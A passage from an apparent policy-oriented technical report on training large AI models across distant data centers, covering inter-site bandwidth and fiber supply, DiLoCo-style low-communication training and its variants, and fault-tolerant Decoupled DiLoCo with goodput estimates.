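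The hardware test used only 12 GPUs with artificial delays, so the results for larger systems come from simulation. Five sites with 600 GPUs each trained 4.3 to 4.7 times as fast as one site. Adding 60 GPUs at a second site to 600 at the first gave no improvement, because sending activations between the sites made each step about 11% longer. A defender collecting scattered chips might therefore do better without the small sites.

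### Physics, money and time

Physics sets a minimum delay but no practical limit on bandwidth, since an operator can always add fibers. Even a ring of 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference, would add only 100 milliseconds to Epoch AI's 4.8-second step. Hollow fiber, in which light travels through air instead of glass, could cut the delay by up to a third, but tensor parallelism between distant sites would still be impractical.

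Distance also creates problems that better equipment can solve. Networks for AI training often avoid losing data by having a congested switch signal the sender to pause. On a long link, a lot of data is already in transit when the signal reaches the sender. *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* (Haim, 2026) describes an 83 km link with a round trip of 0.83 milliseconds. An 800 Gbps port sends 83 megabytes in that time, and the switch at the far end needs room to store it. At 1,000 km, it would need room for a gigabyte per port. According to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), the company uses switches with especially large memories on its longer connections for this reason.

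Money can buy the switches, the fiber and the trench. In an emergency, the harder question is how quickly they can be working.

### What could be ready within days

Links already inside one company's network are the most promising. Meta reports capacities of 16 to 48 Pbps between pairs of regions, well above the 6 Pbps in Epoch AI's design. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, describe these links as part of Meta's multi-site clusters and mention separate regional networks for longer distances.

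But the fastest links may all be fairly short. According to Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025), the company looked for new sites close to existing ones, and its first links between AI sites were short enough to need no intermediate amplifier stations, which are required beyond 150 km. One of these links had twice the capacity of the entire global backbone Meta had built over the previous ten years. Data centers that depend on that older backbone must therefore share much less bandwidth. Palak and colleagues put the usual capacity between two routers in a long-distance network at a few hundred Gbps to a few Tbps.

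The table shows what these speeds mean for a trillion-parameter model and for Epoch AI's model, excluding signal delay. The second row is the 83 km link, which carries 136 Tbps according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026).

| Link | Bandwidth | Gradient of a trillion-parameter model | Gradient of Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Meta's regions | 16–48 Pbps | 1 millisecond or less | 24–72 milliseconds |
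| WhiteFiber, 83 km | 136 Tbps | 0.12 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Ordinary long-distance network | 0.3–3 Tbps | 5–53 seconds | 6–64 minutes |
| One pair of rented cloud servers | 5 Gbps | 53 minutes | 64 hours |

A second site may therefore not help at all on an ordinary network. If one site needs 10 seconds to calculate each step of the trillion-parameter model, two equal sites need 5 seconds plus at least 5 more for the exchange. The operator would also have to displace other traffic. Copying the model to the second site is a smaller problem, because its parameters and training records total about 16 terabytes and take around two minutes to send at 1 Tbps.

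There is much less evidence about links between companies. Meta's network has one part for traffic between its own data centers and another that connects to outside carriers. Data for another company's site would presumably have to leave through the second part, which Meta did not build for training. Customers of a single cloud company also face a limit. Palak and colleagues found that two of Microsoft's cloud servers could exchange no more than 5 Gbps, probably because Microsoft's software capped them. A hundred pairs of servers could reach 500 Gbps and send the trillion-parameter gradient in 32 seconds. A provider could presumably lift the cap quickly, but the shared long-distance link would soon be full.

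Operators can also use dark fiber, cable that is already in the ground but has no equipment connected to it. WhiteFiber's link uses it. This avoids digging, but optical equipment is scarce. The usual wait is 12 to 15 months, up from about three, and some orders take 18 months or longer, according to a RETN white paper described in EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026). In a crisis, a government might redirect equipment meant for other customers. Otherwise, dark fiber would be unusable for at least a year unless its owner had spare equipment.

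Laying new fiber takes the longest. In New Albany, Ohio, Meta joined its own buildings, leased space and cloud capacity into one cluster. All of it lies within about 10 km, but the trenches are up to 20 feet deep and the plan calls for 2.1 million km of fiber. In @Scale's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2026), two members of Meta's network team write that the first site's fiber took from late 2024 to early 2026, which they consider fast because such projects typically take years. The hardest part, they found, was getting permission to dig. Epoch AI's ring would need permits in many states. CBINEWS reports that RETN advises developers building away from existing hubs to involve network operators two to five years before a site opens.

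Higher prices do not change Epoch AI's conclusion about cost. If its entire $410 million network cost 50% more, the increase would be about 0.2% of the price of the data centers. Supply is the bigger problem because RETN expects fiber shortages to last until at least 2028. An emergency order could speed up permits and move one project to the front of the queue, but crews would still need time to dig the trench.

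## Training with rare synchronization

Sites connected by a slow link can also synchronize less often. In low-communication training, several copies of a model train separately for many steps between synchronizations. This requires far less bandwidth, but the calculation differs from ordinary training, so the finished model may be worse. How much worse depends mostly on the number of copies, the time between synchronizations and the size of the model.

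Most current methods descend from DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training). Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) adapted it from federated averaging, which trains a shared model on people's phones without collecting their data. In DiLoCo, a learner is a group of accelerators that trains its own copy of the model. A learner can be a whole site with thousands of accelerators, which use the ordinary forms of parallelism among themselves.

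### One round of DiLoCo

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All learners start from the same parameters.
2. Each learner trains alone for $H$ steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. These are the inner steps.
3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is a list of changes as long as a gradient.
4. The learners average their lists.
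5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the parameters from the start of the round. Every learner begins the next round from the result.

Let $\theta^{(t-1)}$ be the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, and $\theta_m^{(t)}$ the parameters that learner $m$ has reached after its $H$ steps. With $M$ learners, the averaged change is

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_m^{(t)}\right)$$

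and the outer optimizer, a method called Nesterov momentum, computes

$$v^{(t)} = \mu\, v^{(t-1)} + \Delta^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \eta\left(\Delta^{(t)} + \mu\, v^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $v$ is a running total of past changes, $\mu$ determines how slowly old changes fade from it, and $\eta$ scales the whole update. Douillard and colleagues used $\mu = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.7$ and $H = 500$. With $H = 500$, the learners exchange one list every 500 steps, so they send 1/500 as much data as with ordinary data parallelism.

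### Why plain averaging does worse

If $\mu = 0$ and $\eta = 1$, the new shared model is the average of the learners' models. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of momentum on a model with 178 million parameters. With eight learners, the loss was 2.990 without momentum and 2.950 with it. With 128 learners, it was 3.601 without momentum and 3.355 with it. They tuned $\eta$ in both cases, so a poorly chosen step size does not explain the higher loss without momentum.

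The likely reason is that the learners' changes have little in common. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) found that different learners' changes pointed in almost unrelated directions for most of the training run. If eight changes of equal length point in unrelated directions, their average is only about 35% as long as each one. Most of what cancels is noise, but the useful part that remains is small.

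Momentum recovers more of the useful part by adding it up over many rounds. With the settings above, a change that points the same way in every round is eventually multiplied by seven, while the random part grows less than twofold. In 2023, the researchers tentatively suggested that Nesterov momentum is especially helpful when each change covers hundreds of steps.

### The 2023 experiments

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues took a partly trained model with 150 million parameters and trained it further with eight learners for 128 rounds of 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same data and amount of computation but an eight times larger batch.

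Rare synchronization can still reduce model quality. When the researchers kept the original batch size and took eight times as many steps instead, the same data and computation gave a perplexity of 14.72. That run would take eight times as long, too slow for a developer who needs a model quickly, but it shows that the large batch had weakened the data-parallel run.

The experiments were also an early sign that adding learners brings diminishing returns. One learner reached a perplexity of 16.23, eight reached 15.02 and 64 reached 14.96. Every learner took the same number of steps, so the run with 64 learners used eight times as much computation as the run with eight, but its perplexity was only 0.06 lower.

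### Streaming DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo reduces total traffic but sends it in bursts. The link is idle for $H$ steps, then all the learners stop while the complete list of changes crosses it. Streaming DiLoCo, the 2025 version, modifies the method in three ways.

The learners send the model in fragments of a few layers each. With $H = 100$ and two fragments, they might exchange the first after steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second after steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges. The total traffic is the same but more evenly spread over time. For a model with 24 layers in groups of three, the largest single transfer is an eighth as big.

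The learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each learner has already changed its own version, so it blends the two. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The researchers recommend a limit of five steps, because longer delays saved little more time.

Finally, the learners send each change as a 4-bit number instead of a 32-bit one. One bit gives the sign and three give the size, so a change can have only eight sizes. The learners still use 32 bits when they add up the changes they receive. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality from the coarser numbers, even in models with billions of parameters.

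In a simulation of a model with 100 billion parameters and steps of 4.9 seconds, keeping the accelerators calculating 95% of the time required 391 Gbps with data parallelism, 49 Gbps with the original DiLoCo and 1.1 Gbps with Streaming DiLoCo. Both DiLoCo versions synchronized each parameter every 100 steps ($H = 100$), or about every 490 seconds. As a rough check, sending 100 billion 4-bit numbers over 490 seconds requires about 0.8 Gbps, which is close to the simulated figure for Streaming DiLoCo.

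The researchers also trained a real model with a billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two learners and $H = 100$. Its loss was 2.45, the same as with data parallelism, and the learners exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. With four learners the loss was 2.47.

DiLoCo stores the shared parameters and the running total $v$ in addition to the parameters and optimizer records that data parallelism stores, which takes about 66% more memory. With fragments, most of this extra data can stay in a server's ordinary memory until it is needed, so the accelerators need only about 2% more memory for the 100-billion-parameter model.

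### Making the messages smaller

Learners can compress an update through quantization, which means sending fewer bits per number, or sparsification, which means sending only some of the numbers, such as the largest quarter. Both methods discard information, and small changes are the most likely to disappear.

Error feedback limits the error caused by compressing updates. Each learner records the difference between the update it calculated and the one it sent, and adds this difference to its next update before compressing it. Suppose a parameter should change by 0.3 in every round, but the format can represent only 0 and 1. Rounding alone would give 0 every time, so the parameter would never change. Error feedback carries the remainders forward until they are large enough to round to 1, so the learner sends a 1 in about three rounds out of ten.

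In the Streaming DiLoCo tests, quantization worked better than sparsification, especially sparsification that dropped numbers at random. The two can be combined. Epoch AI calculates that sending a quarter of the numbers at 4 bits each would shrink an 8-bit exchange eightfold. The real saving would be smaller, because the learners also have to send the positions of those numbers.

### What eight learners cost

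Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison with data parallelism in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight learners, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. They then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four learners. In these runs $H$ was 30, and the total amount of data did not depend on the number of learners.

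A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself, but it can be converted into computation. In the data-parallel runs, loss fell in proportion to $N^{-0.0953}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the computation $C$ grew with $N^2$, and loss was proportional to $C^{-0.0477}$. Turning this around gives

$$k \approx \left(\frac{L_M}{L_{\text{DP}}}\right)^{21}$$

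where $L_M$ is the loss with $M$ learners and $L_{\text{DP}}$ is the loss with data parallelism. A data-parallel run could have matched the DiLoCo model with $1/k$ of the computation. A loss that is 1% higher therefore wastes roughly a fifth of the computation.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | Two learners | Four learners | Eight learners | $k$ for eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2 |
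| 335 million | 2.784 | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | |

Epoch AI reads the same study as showing that going from one learner to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in computation. That is right for the 335-million-parameter model but too pessimistic for the largest model tested with eight learners. (A single DiLoCo learner does slightly better than data parallelism, because outer momentum helps even when there is nothing to average. Measured against that, eight learners cost a factor of 1.6 at 335 million parameters and 1.35 at 2.4 billion.)

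The gap for eight learners shrank steadily as models grew, which is encouraging for training very large models this way. The results for four learners are less encouraging. Their gap shrank from 2.0% to 0.3% between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters, but it was no smaller at 4 or 10 billion. This may be because Charles and colleagues did not tune the settings for those two models directly, or because the gap has a floor. At 10 billion parameters, the gap corresponds to about 6% of the computation, so two to four large sites could pool their accelerators with little waste.

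DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches. In the study's fitted formula, the best batch size roughly doubles as the number of learners rises from one to eight, so the run needs about half as many steps. This partly relaxes the limit that the critical batch size places on data parallelism.

### From eight learners to 10,000

Epoch AI extends its estimate to 10,000 nodes in what it calls a naive extrapolation, and expects training at that scale to need six times as much computation as centralized training. The calculation assumes that every eightfold increase in the number of nodes multiplies the required computation by 1.5. Going from one node to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and $1.5^{4.4}$ is about 6.

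The answer depends heavily on the starting point. With the factor of 1.25 from the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the factor for 10,000 learners would be 2.7. A formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their results gives nearly 9. All these numbers are based on experiments with at most eight learners.

Horoi and colleagues have since tested up to 128 learners on their 178-million-parameter model. The next table shows their results, converted with the same formula as before. The conversion is approximate because they used different training data, but at eight learners their gap of 2.4% almost matches the 2.3% that Charles and colleagues found for a model of that size. The last column shows results for IsoLoCo, an improved method they propose.

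| Learners | Epoch AI's rule | DiLoCo, measured | IsoLoCo, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| 128 | 2.6 | 24 | 7.0 |

DiLoCo's efficiency falls much faster as learners are added than Epoch AI's rule predicts. With 32 learners, a quarter of the computation is useful, equivalent to eight learners at full efficiency. With 128, only about 1/24 is useful, equivalent to about five, so on a model this small, adding the last 96 learners reduces the total useful computation.

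The penalty is smaller for larger models here too. With 64 learners, the factor fell from 8.8 at 178 million parameters to 5.8 at 512 million. Models large enough to need dozens of sites would be thousands of times larger, so their penalty could be far lower than in the table. But nobody has published a comparison with dozens of learners at anything like that size. For 10,000 learners, the evidence doesn't support Epoch AI's factor of 6 or any other particular number.

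### Why more learners do worse

Drift, in which the learners' models move further apart the longer they train alone, is probably not the main problem. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, trained a 178-million-parameter model with 64 learners that averaged their models after every step, which leaves no time to drift. With AdamW, the loss was still 9.6% higher than with data parallelism, compared with 11.4% higher when the learners took 30 steps between exchanges.

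The problem starts because data parallelism averages the accelerators' gradients before the optimizer processes them, whereas DiLoCo averages after each learner has run the optimizer on its own gradient. AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient according to how large that parameter's gradients have recently been, so the two orders produce different results. Suppose two learners calculate gradients of 3 and −1 for some parameter. Their average is 1. If each learner first rescales its gradient to a size of one, the gradients become 1 and −1, which average to 0.

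More learners make this worse because each one receives a smaller share of the batch, so its gradient is noisier. Belilovsky and colleagues argue that an inner optimizer should spread this noise evenly over all directions, so that no direction dominates the average. Two newer optimizers, SOAP and SPlus, come closer to this than AdamW. When a 512-million-parameter model was trained with 96 learners and $H = 30$, its loss was higher than under data parallelism with the same optimizer by 12% for AdamW, 7.7% for Muon, 4.4% for SOAP and 2.1% for SPlus.

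These percentages make SPlus look slightly better than it should, because its data-parallel result was worse than SOAP's. It is fairer to compare the best model from 96 learners, which had a loss of 2.663, with the best data-parallel model, which had a loss of 2.563. The 3.9% difference corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in computation, while Epoch AI's rule predicts 2.4. So the rule is much too optimistic for the original DiLoCo with many learners, but it looks reasonable with better optimizers and up to about a hundred learners.

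### Merging the changes more carefully

Horoi and colleagues improved the averaging rather than the inner optimizer. They noticed that step 4 of DiLoCo resembles model merging, in which developers combine several specialized versions of a model into one. Of the five merging methods they tried in place of the plain average, only Iso-C was clearly better.

Each large table of parameters has a matching table of averaged changes. The table of changes is a sum of simple patterns, and a few strong ones usually dominate it. Iso-C gives all the patterns the same strength, and IsoLoCo then adds DiLoCo's momentum. Only weakening the dominant patterns worked nearly as well as the full method, so most of the benefit came from that step.

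IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo was largest with many learners. With 128 learners, its loss was 9.7% higher than data parallelism's, compared with 16.5% for DiLoCo. With eight learners, it improved on DiLoCo by 2.4% at 512 million parameters and 1.2% at one billion. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink further in larger models, where DiLoCo already does better.

### Gossip instead of a full exchange

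A ring all-reduce is only as fast as its slowest link, and one broken link can force all the learners to restart the exchange. Gossip methods avoid this by having each learner average with only one or a few others at a time. Each round of averaging in random pairs cuts the models' mean squared distance from their overall average by about half. The models never match exactly, but DiLoCo already tolerates some divergence between exchanges.

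*NoLoCo* (2025) eliminates the full exchange. Its experiments showed up to 4% lower perplexity than DiLoCo and up to four times faster training. The speedups were largest when there were many learners and network delays varied a lot. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise argues that averaging with at most two neighbors is more efficient than an all-reduce.

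*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) splits the exchange into two parts. The learners average their parameters in the background while they take their next inner steps. They wait only for the second part, a quick exchange of their latest changes between pairs. On models with up to about a billion parameters, this greatly reduced idle time, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo.

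Gossip is most useful for large groups of learners on unreliable connections. With only two learners, averaging in pairs is the same as averaging across the whole group, and a handful of large sites on good links would gain little from it. Such sites may have more trouble with unequal speeds, since in DiLoCo the faster learners must wait for the slowest at the end of each round. Decoupled DiLoCo, another 2026 variant, addresses that problem.

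### A trillion parameters over 5 Gbps

With ordinary data parallelism, two sites on a 5 Gbps link needed 3,200 seconds to exchange the trillion-parameter model's 16-bit gradient after every 5-second step. At 4 bits per number, the exchange takes 800 seconds, the same time as 160 steps. If the sites synchronize only once every 160 steps ($H = 160$), they could in principle both calculate and send data continuously.

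This works well only if the updates arrive soon enough. If the learners sent the whole model at once, each update would be 160 steps old on arrival, far beyond the ten steps that Streaming DiLoCo tolerated with little loss. If they instead divide the model into 32 fragments, each takes 25 seconds to send, or five steps, which is the recommended limit. A model with 96 layers, like GPT-3, would have three layers per fragment, the size Douillard and colleagues chose.

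*LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that overlaps a complete exchange with a full round of inner steps. The learners keep two versions of the shared model and train them alternately, so that the changes to one are in transit while the learners work on the other. This gave a lower loss than earlier methods with the same amount of overlap, but it was tested only with up to 500 million parameters and 16 learners.

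More than two learners would need a longer interval between synchronizations. With eight learners in a simple ring, each sends 1.75 times the size of its update, so the exchange would take 1,400 seconds, or the time of 280 steps.

The remaining problem is whether the model still learns well when the learners synchronize so rarely. Several experiments have varied the interval:

| Experiment | Parameters | Learners | Change in $H$ | Increase in loss |
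|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | 150 million | 8 | 50 to 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo | 178 million | 8 | 30 to 120 | 0.9% |
| Horoi and colleagues, DiLoCo | 178 million | 8 | 30 to 240 | 2.0% |
| Douillard and colleagues, 2025 | 1 billion | 2 | 30 to 100 | about 0.8% |
| Douillard and colleagues, 2025 | 1 billion | 4 | 30 to 100 | about 1.2% |

For eight learners and a small model, Horoi and colleagues' results suggest that going from 30 steps between synchronizations to 160 would raise the loss by about 1.2%, equivalent to losing a little over a fifth of the computation. Better merging doesn't remove this penalty. IsoLoCo's lead over DiLoCo shrank from 0.061 at 30 steps to 0.017 at 240. But those runs had fewer than 7,000 steps, so at $H = 240$ the learners synchronized only 28 times, compared with thousands in a long run. That left momentum little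 time to build up.

Larger models probably also tolerate rare synchronization better. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps and found that lengthening the interval raised the loss less in larger models. With two learners and $H = 100$, Douillard and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.26, compared with 2.25 for data parallelism. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval during training instead of fixing it in advance, which might allow long intervals when they do the least harm.

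Two sites could therefore probably train the trillion-parameter model over 5 Gbps with a modest loss of quality. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller models. The largest in these controlled comparisons had 10 billion parameters at $H = 30$ and 4 billion at $H = 100$. INTELLECT-1, which contributors trained over the internet with 100 steps between exchanges, also had 10 billion parameters, according to Epoch AI. None of the comparisons used a mixture of experts, in which each learner would see fewer tokens per expert between exchanges.

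A developer can also avoid most of this uncertainty by finding a somewhat faster link. At 25 Gbps, the 4-bit exchange takes 160 seconds, the time of 32 training steps. That is close to the interval that Charles and colleagues studied most. Five pairs of rented cloud servers could supply that bandwidth. A hundred pairs would finish the exchange in 8 seconds, if the provider's network could carry the traffic.

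## Training when sites run at their own pace

Most of the training methods described so far make the sites wait for one another. With ordinary data parallelism they wait after every step, and with DiLoCo they wait after every round. The waits are short if all the accelerators work and run at the same speed, but in a very large training run some are usually broken or slow.

### Why lockstep fails as clusters grow

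If chips fail independently, the average time between failures in a cluster is the average for one chip divided by the number of chips:

$$\text{MTBF}_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{\text{MTBF}_{\text{chip}}}{N}$$

MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and $N$ is the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 8,760 chips has about one failure an hour, because a year has 8,760 hours. With 150,000 chips, there is a failure about every three and a half minutes, and with 1.2 million, about every 26 seconds.

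In lockstep training, one failure stops every chip. Engineers express the loss as goodput, the share of allotted computing time spent on useful training steps. If failures come every $T$ seconds on average and each stops the cluster for $r$ seconds, goodput is roughly

$$G \approx \frac{T}{T + r}$$

With stops of 20 seconds, goodput is 91% for 150,000 chips but only 57% for 1.2 million. An operator could divide the 1.2 million chips into eight groups of 150,000 that do not wait for one another. Each group would then have a goodput of 91%, and so would the whole cluster. The chips would fail as often as before, but each failure would stop only an eighth of them.

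Slow chips also delay lockstep training, because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes. Dispersed sites are especially likely to have chips of unequal speed. Douillard (2026) notes in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of a new training method, that new generations of hardware do not arrive everywhere at once.

### Learners and a synchronizer

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each learner trains its own copy of the model, as in DiLoCo, and sends it in fragments, as in Streaming DiLoCo, but the learners no longer have to run at the same pace. A separate program, the synchronizer, holds the shared version of the model and runs the outer optimizer. It needs so little computation that it can run on ordinary processors, which fail less often than accelerators.

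In the experiments the model has 24 fragments. The synchronizer updates one fragment per step, so each gets an update every 24 steps:

1. After every training step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received the fragment.
2. The synchronizer waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, called the quorum. In most of the experiments this was just one.
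3. It then waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that more learners can report.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that has reported and averages their changes, with more weight for some learners than for others.
5. The outer optimizer applies the average, and the synchronizer sends the new fragment to all the learners, which overwrite their own versions.

The learners keep training throughout. If one is broken or late, the synchronizer leaves it out of that update.

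The grace window uses time that is available anyway. An update may take up to two training steps, so the spare time is

$$t_{\text{slack}} = 2\,t_{\text{step}} - (t_{\text{quorum}} + t_{\text{sync}})$$

If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum takes 1 second and the exchange takes another 5, the synchronizer has 4 seconds to spare. It can use most of them to wait for more learners without delaying any learner.

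An experiment with two generations of Google's TPUs showed how much this matters. Four learners ran on each generation, and the slowest was 18% behind the fastest. The researchers added another 10% of artificial variation and trained a model with 2 billion parameters under three rules. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven vision tests:

| Rule | Goodput | Text | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
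| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the synchronizer usually had changes from only one learner, so it could not average out the noise.

### Weighing unequal contributions

The weight of a learner's changes depends on the number of tokens it has processed, $c_{\text{tokens}}$, and the number of steps it has taken, $c_{\text{steps}}$:

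$$w = c_{\text{tokens}} \times \frac{c_{\text{tokens}}}{c_{\text{steps}}}$$

Suppose a healthy learner processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps, which gives it a weight of 24 (counting tokens in millions). A learner at half the speed processes 12 million tokens in 12 steps and has a weight of 12. A third learner has lost half its chips but still takes 24 steps, each with half the usual data. It also processes 12 million tokens, but its weight is only 6, because smaller batches give noisier gradients.

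Unlike DiLoCo, Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths and directions of the learners' changes separately, then combines the two, so the update no longer shrinks as the number of learners grows. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6. Iso-C, the merging method that worked best for Horoi and colleagues, did worse here than plain averaging. Douillard, Rush and colleagues suggest that such methods suit models that have trained apart for a long time, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo's learners merge a fragment at almost every step.

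### How a failed learner returns

After a short interruption, a learner resumes from where it stopped and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a long one, it has to copy the current parameters and the inner optimizer's records from another learner, which keeps training while it sends them. The returning learner stores any fragments that arrive during the copy and applies them afterward. New learners join the same way.

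The copy can take up to 24 steps before the rest of the system has to wait. This could be a serious problem on slow links, because the copy contains three numbers for every parameter. For a trillion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers, that is 48 trillion bits. If each step takes 5 seconds, the link needs 400 Gbps to deliver the copy in time. At 5 Gbps, the transfer would take two hours and 40 minutes. A link that is just fast enough for training may be far too slow for recovery, unless the developer accepts a much older copy than Google's researchers did.

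### Simulated failures

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the design with chaos engineering, the practice of causing failures on purpose to see how a system copes. They used about 1,000 real chips to imitate clusters of more than a million. A simulator listed events, such as which chips fail and when they return, and the real training run then followed the list. Whenever a group of simulated chips dropped out, the run reduced its batch size in proportion.

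The simulator also calculated goodput, assuming one failure per chip per year and tens of seconds to reorganize the cluster after each failure:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 300,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, not elastic | 72% | 57% | 27% | 18% |
| One cluster, elastic | 88% | 80% | 58% | 40% |
| Two learners | 94% | 88% | 70% | 54% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 96% | 88% | 80% |
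| 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 93% | 86% |

An elastic run can drop the group of chips that contains a failure and continue with the rest, but it has to pause while it reorganizes. Google's announcement compares the 88% for eight learners with the 27% for a run that is not elastic. The 58% for an elastic run is a fairer comparison, since Google had already used elastic training for its Gemini 2.5 models. A run that would take 100 days without failures takes 114 days at 88%, 172 days at 58% and 370 days at 27%.

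In these results, $M$ learners have about the same goodput as a single elastic cluster with $1/M$ as many chips. Eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total match one cluster of 150,000, consistent with the estimate at the start of this section.

The advantage is smaller at sizes closer to today's. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s but probably far fewer chips, because it uses newer, faster ones. With 300,000 chips, the simulation gives 80% for an elastic cluster and 96% for eight learners. The researchers also call their failure rate aggressive and say they chose the numbers of chips arbitrarily. If each chip failed only once every four years, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have failures no more often than the 300,000-chip cluster in the table.

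### The quality of the trained models

Simulation cannot show whether learners that rarely agree will produce a good model, so the researchers also trained real ones. The table compares data parallelism (DP) with eight decoupled learners, without failures:

| Model | Training tokens | Text, DP | Text, decoupled | Vision, DP | Vision, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
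| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Mixture of experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The paper reports that Decoupled DiLoCo matched data parallelism at every size. The text scores support this, but its vision scores were slightly lower in each of the three shorter runs at the top of the table. The two runs with a trillion tokens or more show no such gap, and frontier developers would also train for a long time.

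Frequent failures did little further harm. At the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, the 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision after a trillion tokens, almost the same as without failures. The mixture of experts scored 68.4 and 54.3. The mixture-of-experts result is useful because the earlier comparisons of DiLoCo with data parallelism left out such models. These models need a training penalty that keeps the router from sending too many tokens to the same few experts. Each learner can apply the penalty only to its own tokens, which could have left the experts unevenly used across the whole run.

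Benchmark scores are a coarse measure, though. Charles and colleagues found that training a 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight synchronous learners wasted about a fifth of the computation. In the new experiments, ten times as much data raised the 2-billion-parameter model's text score by 6.7 points. At that rate, losing a fifth of the data would lower the score by roughly 0.7 points, the same as the gap in the first row. But changing only how the model was divided into fragments moved the score by up to a point. These tests can therefore rule out a large loss of quality, but a 20% waste of computation could easily go unnoticed.

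The researchers also gave three versions of the 5-billion-parameter model the same post-training. The two trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored about 3 points lower than the data-parallel version on a knowledge test and 5 to 12 points higher on a mathematics test. The two differed by almost 7 points in mathematics, so chance probably explains much of these differences. The results showed no sign of a defect that appears only in post-training.

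### Adding spare capacity midway

Independent learners also make it easier to use chips that are available for only part of a run. A defender might have such chips if companies released their accelerators a few at a time, or only at night.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues imitated such a day-night cycle with a 2-billion-parameter model. Four learners were always available, and between one and 12 more joined at intervals. Every run used the same total amount of computation, half of it during the periods with extra learners. For comparison, the researchers gave data-parallel training the same extra capacity:

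| Extra capacity while available | Training time, decoupled | Training time, data parallel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The decoupled times are almost exactly the best possible. If half the work runs at normal speed and the other half at double speed, the total time is $0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75$. Data parallelism lost time because all members had to wait while new ones received the model, and because each step's exchange then had to reach more distant chips. Small additions slowed it down. The decoupled models' test scores stayed about the same, averaging 60.6 on text without extra learners and 60.7 with 12 of them.

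### Four regions of the United States

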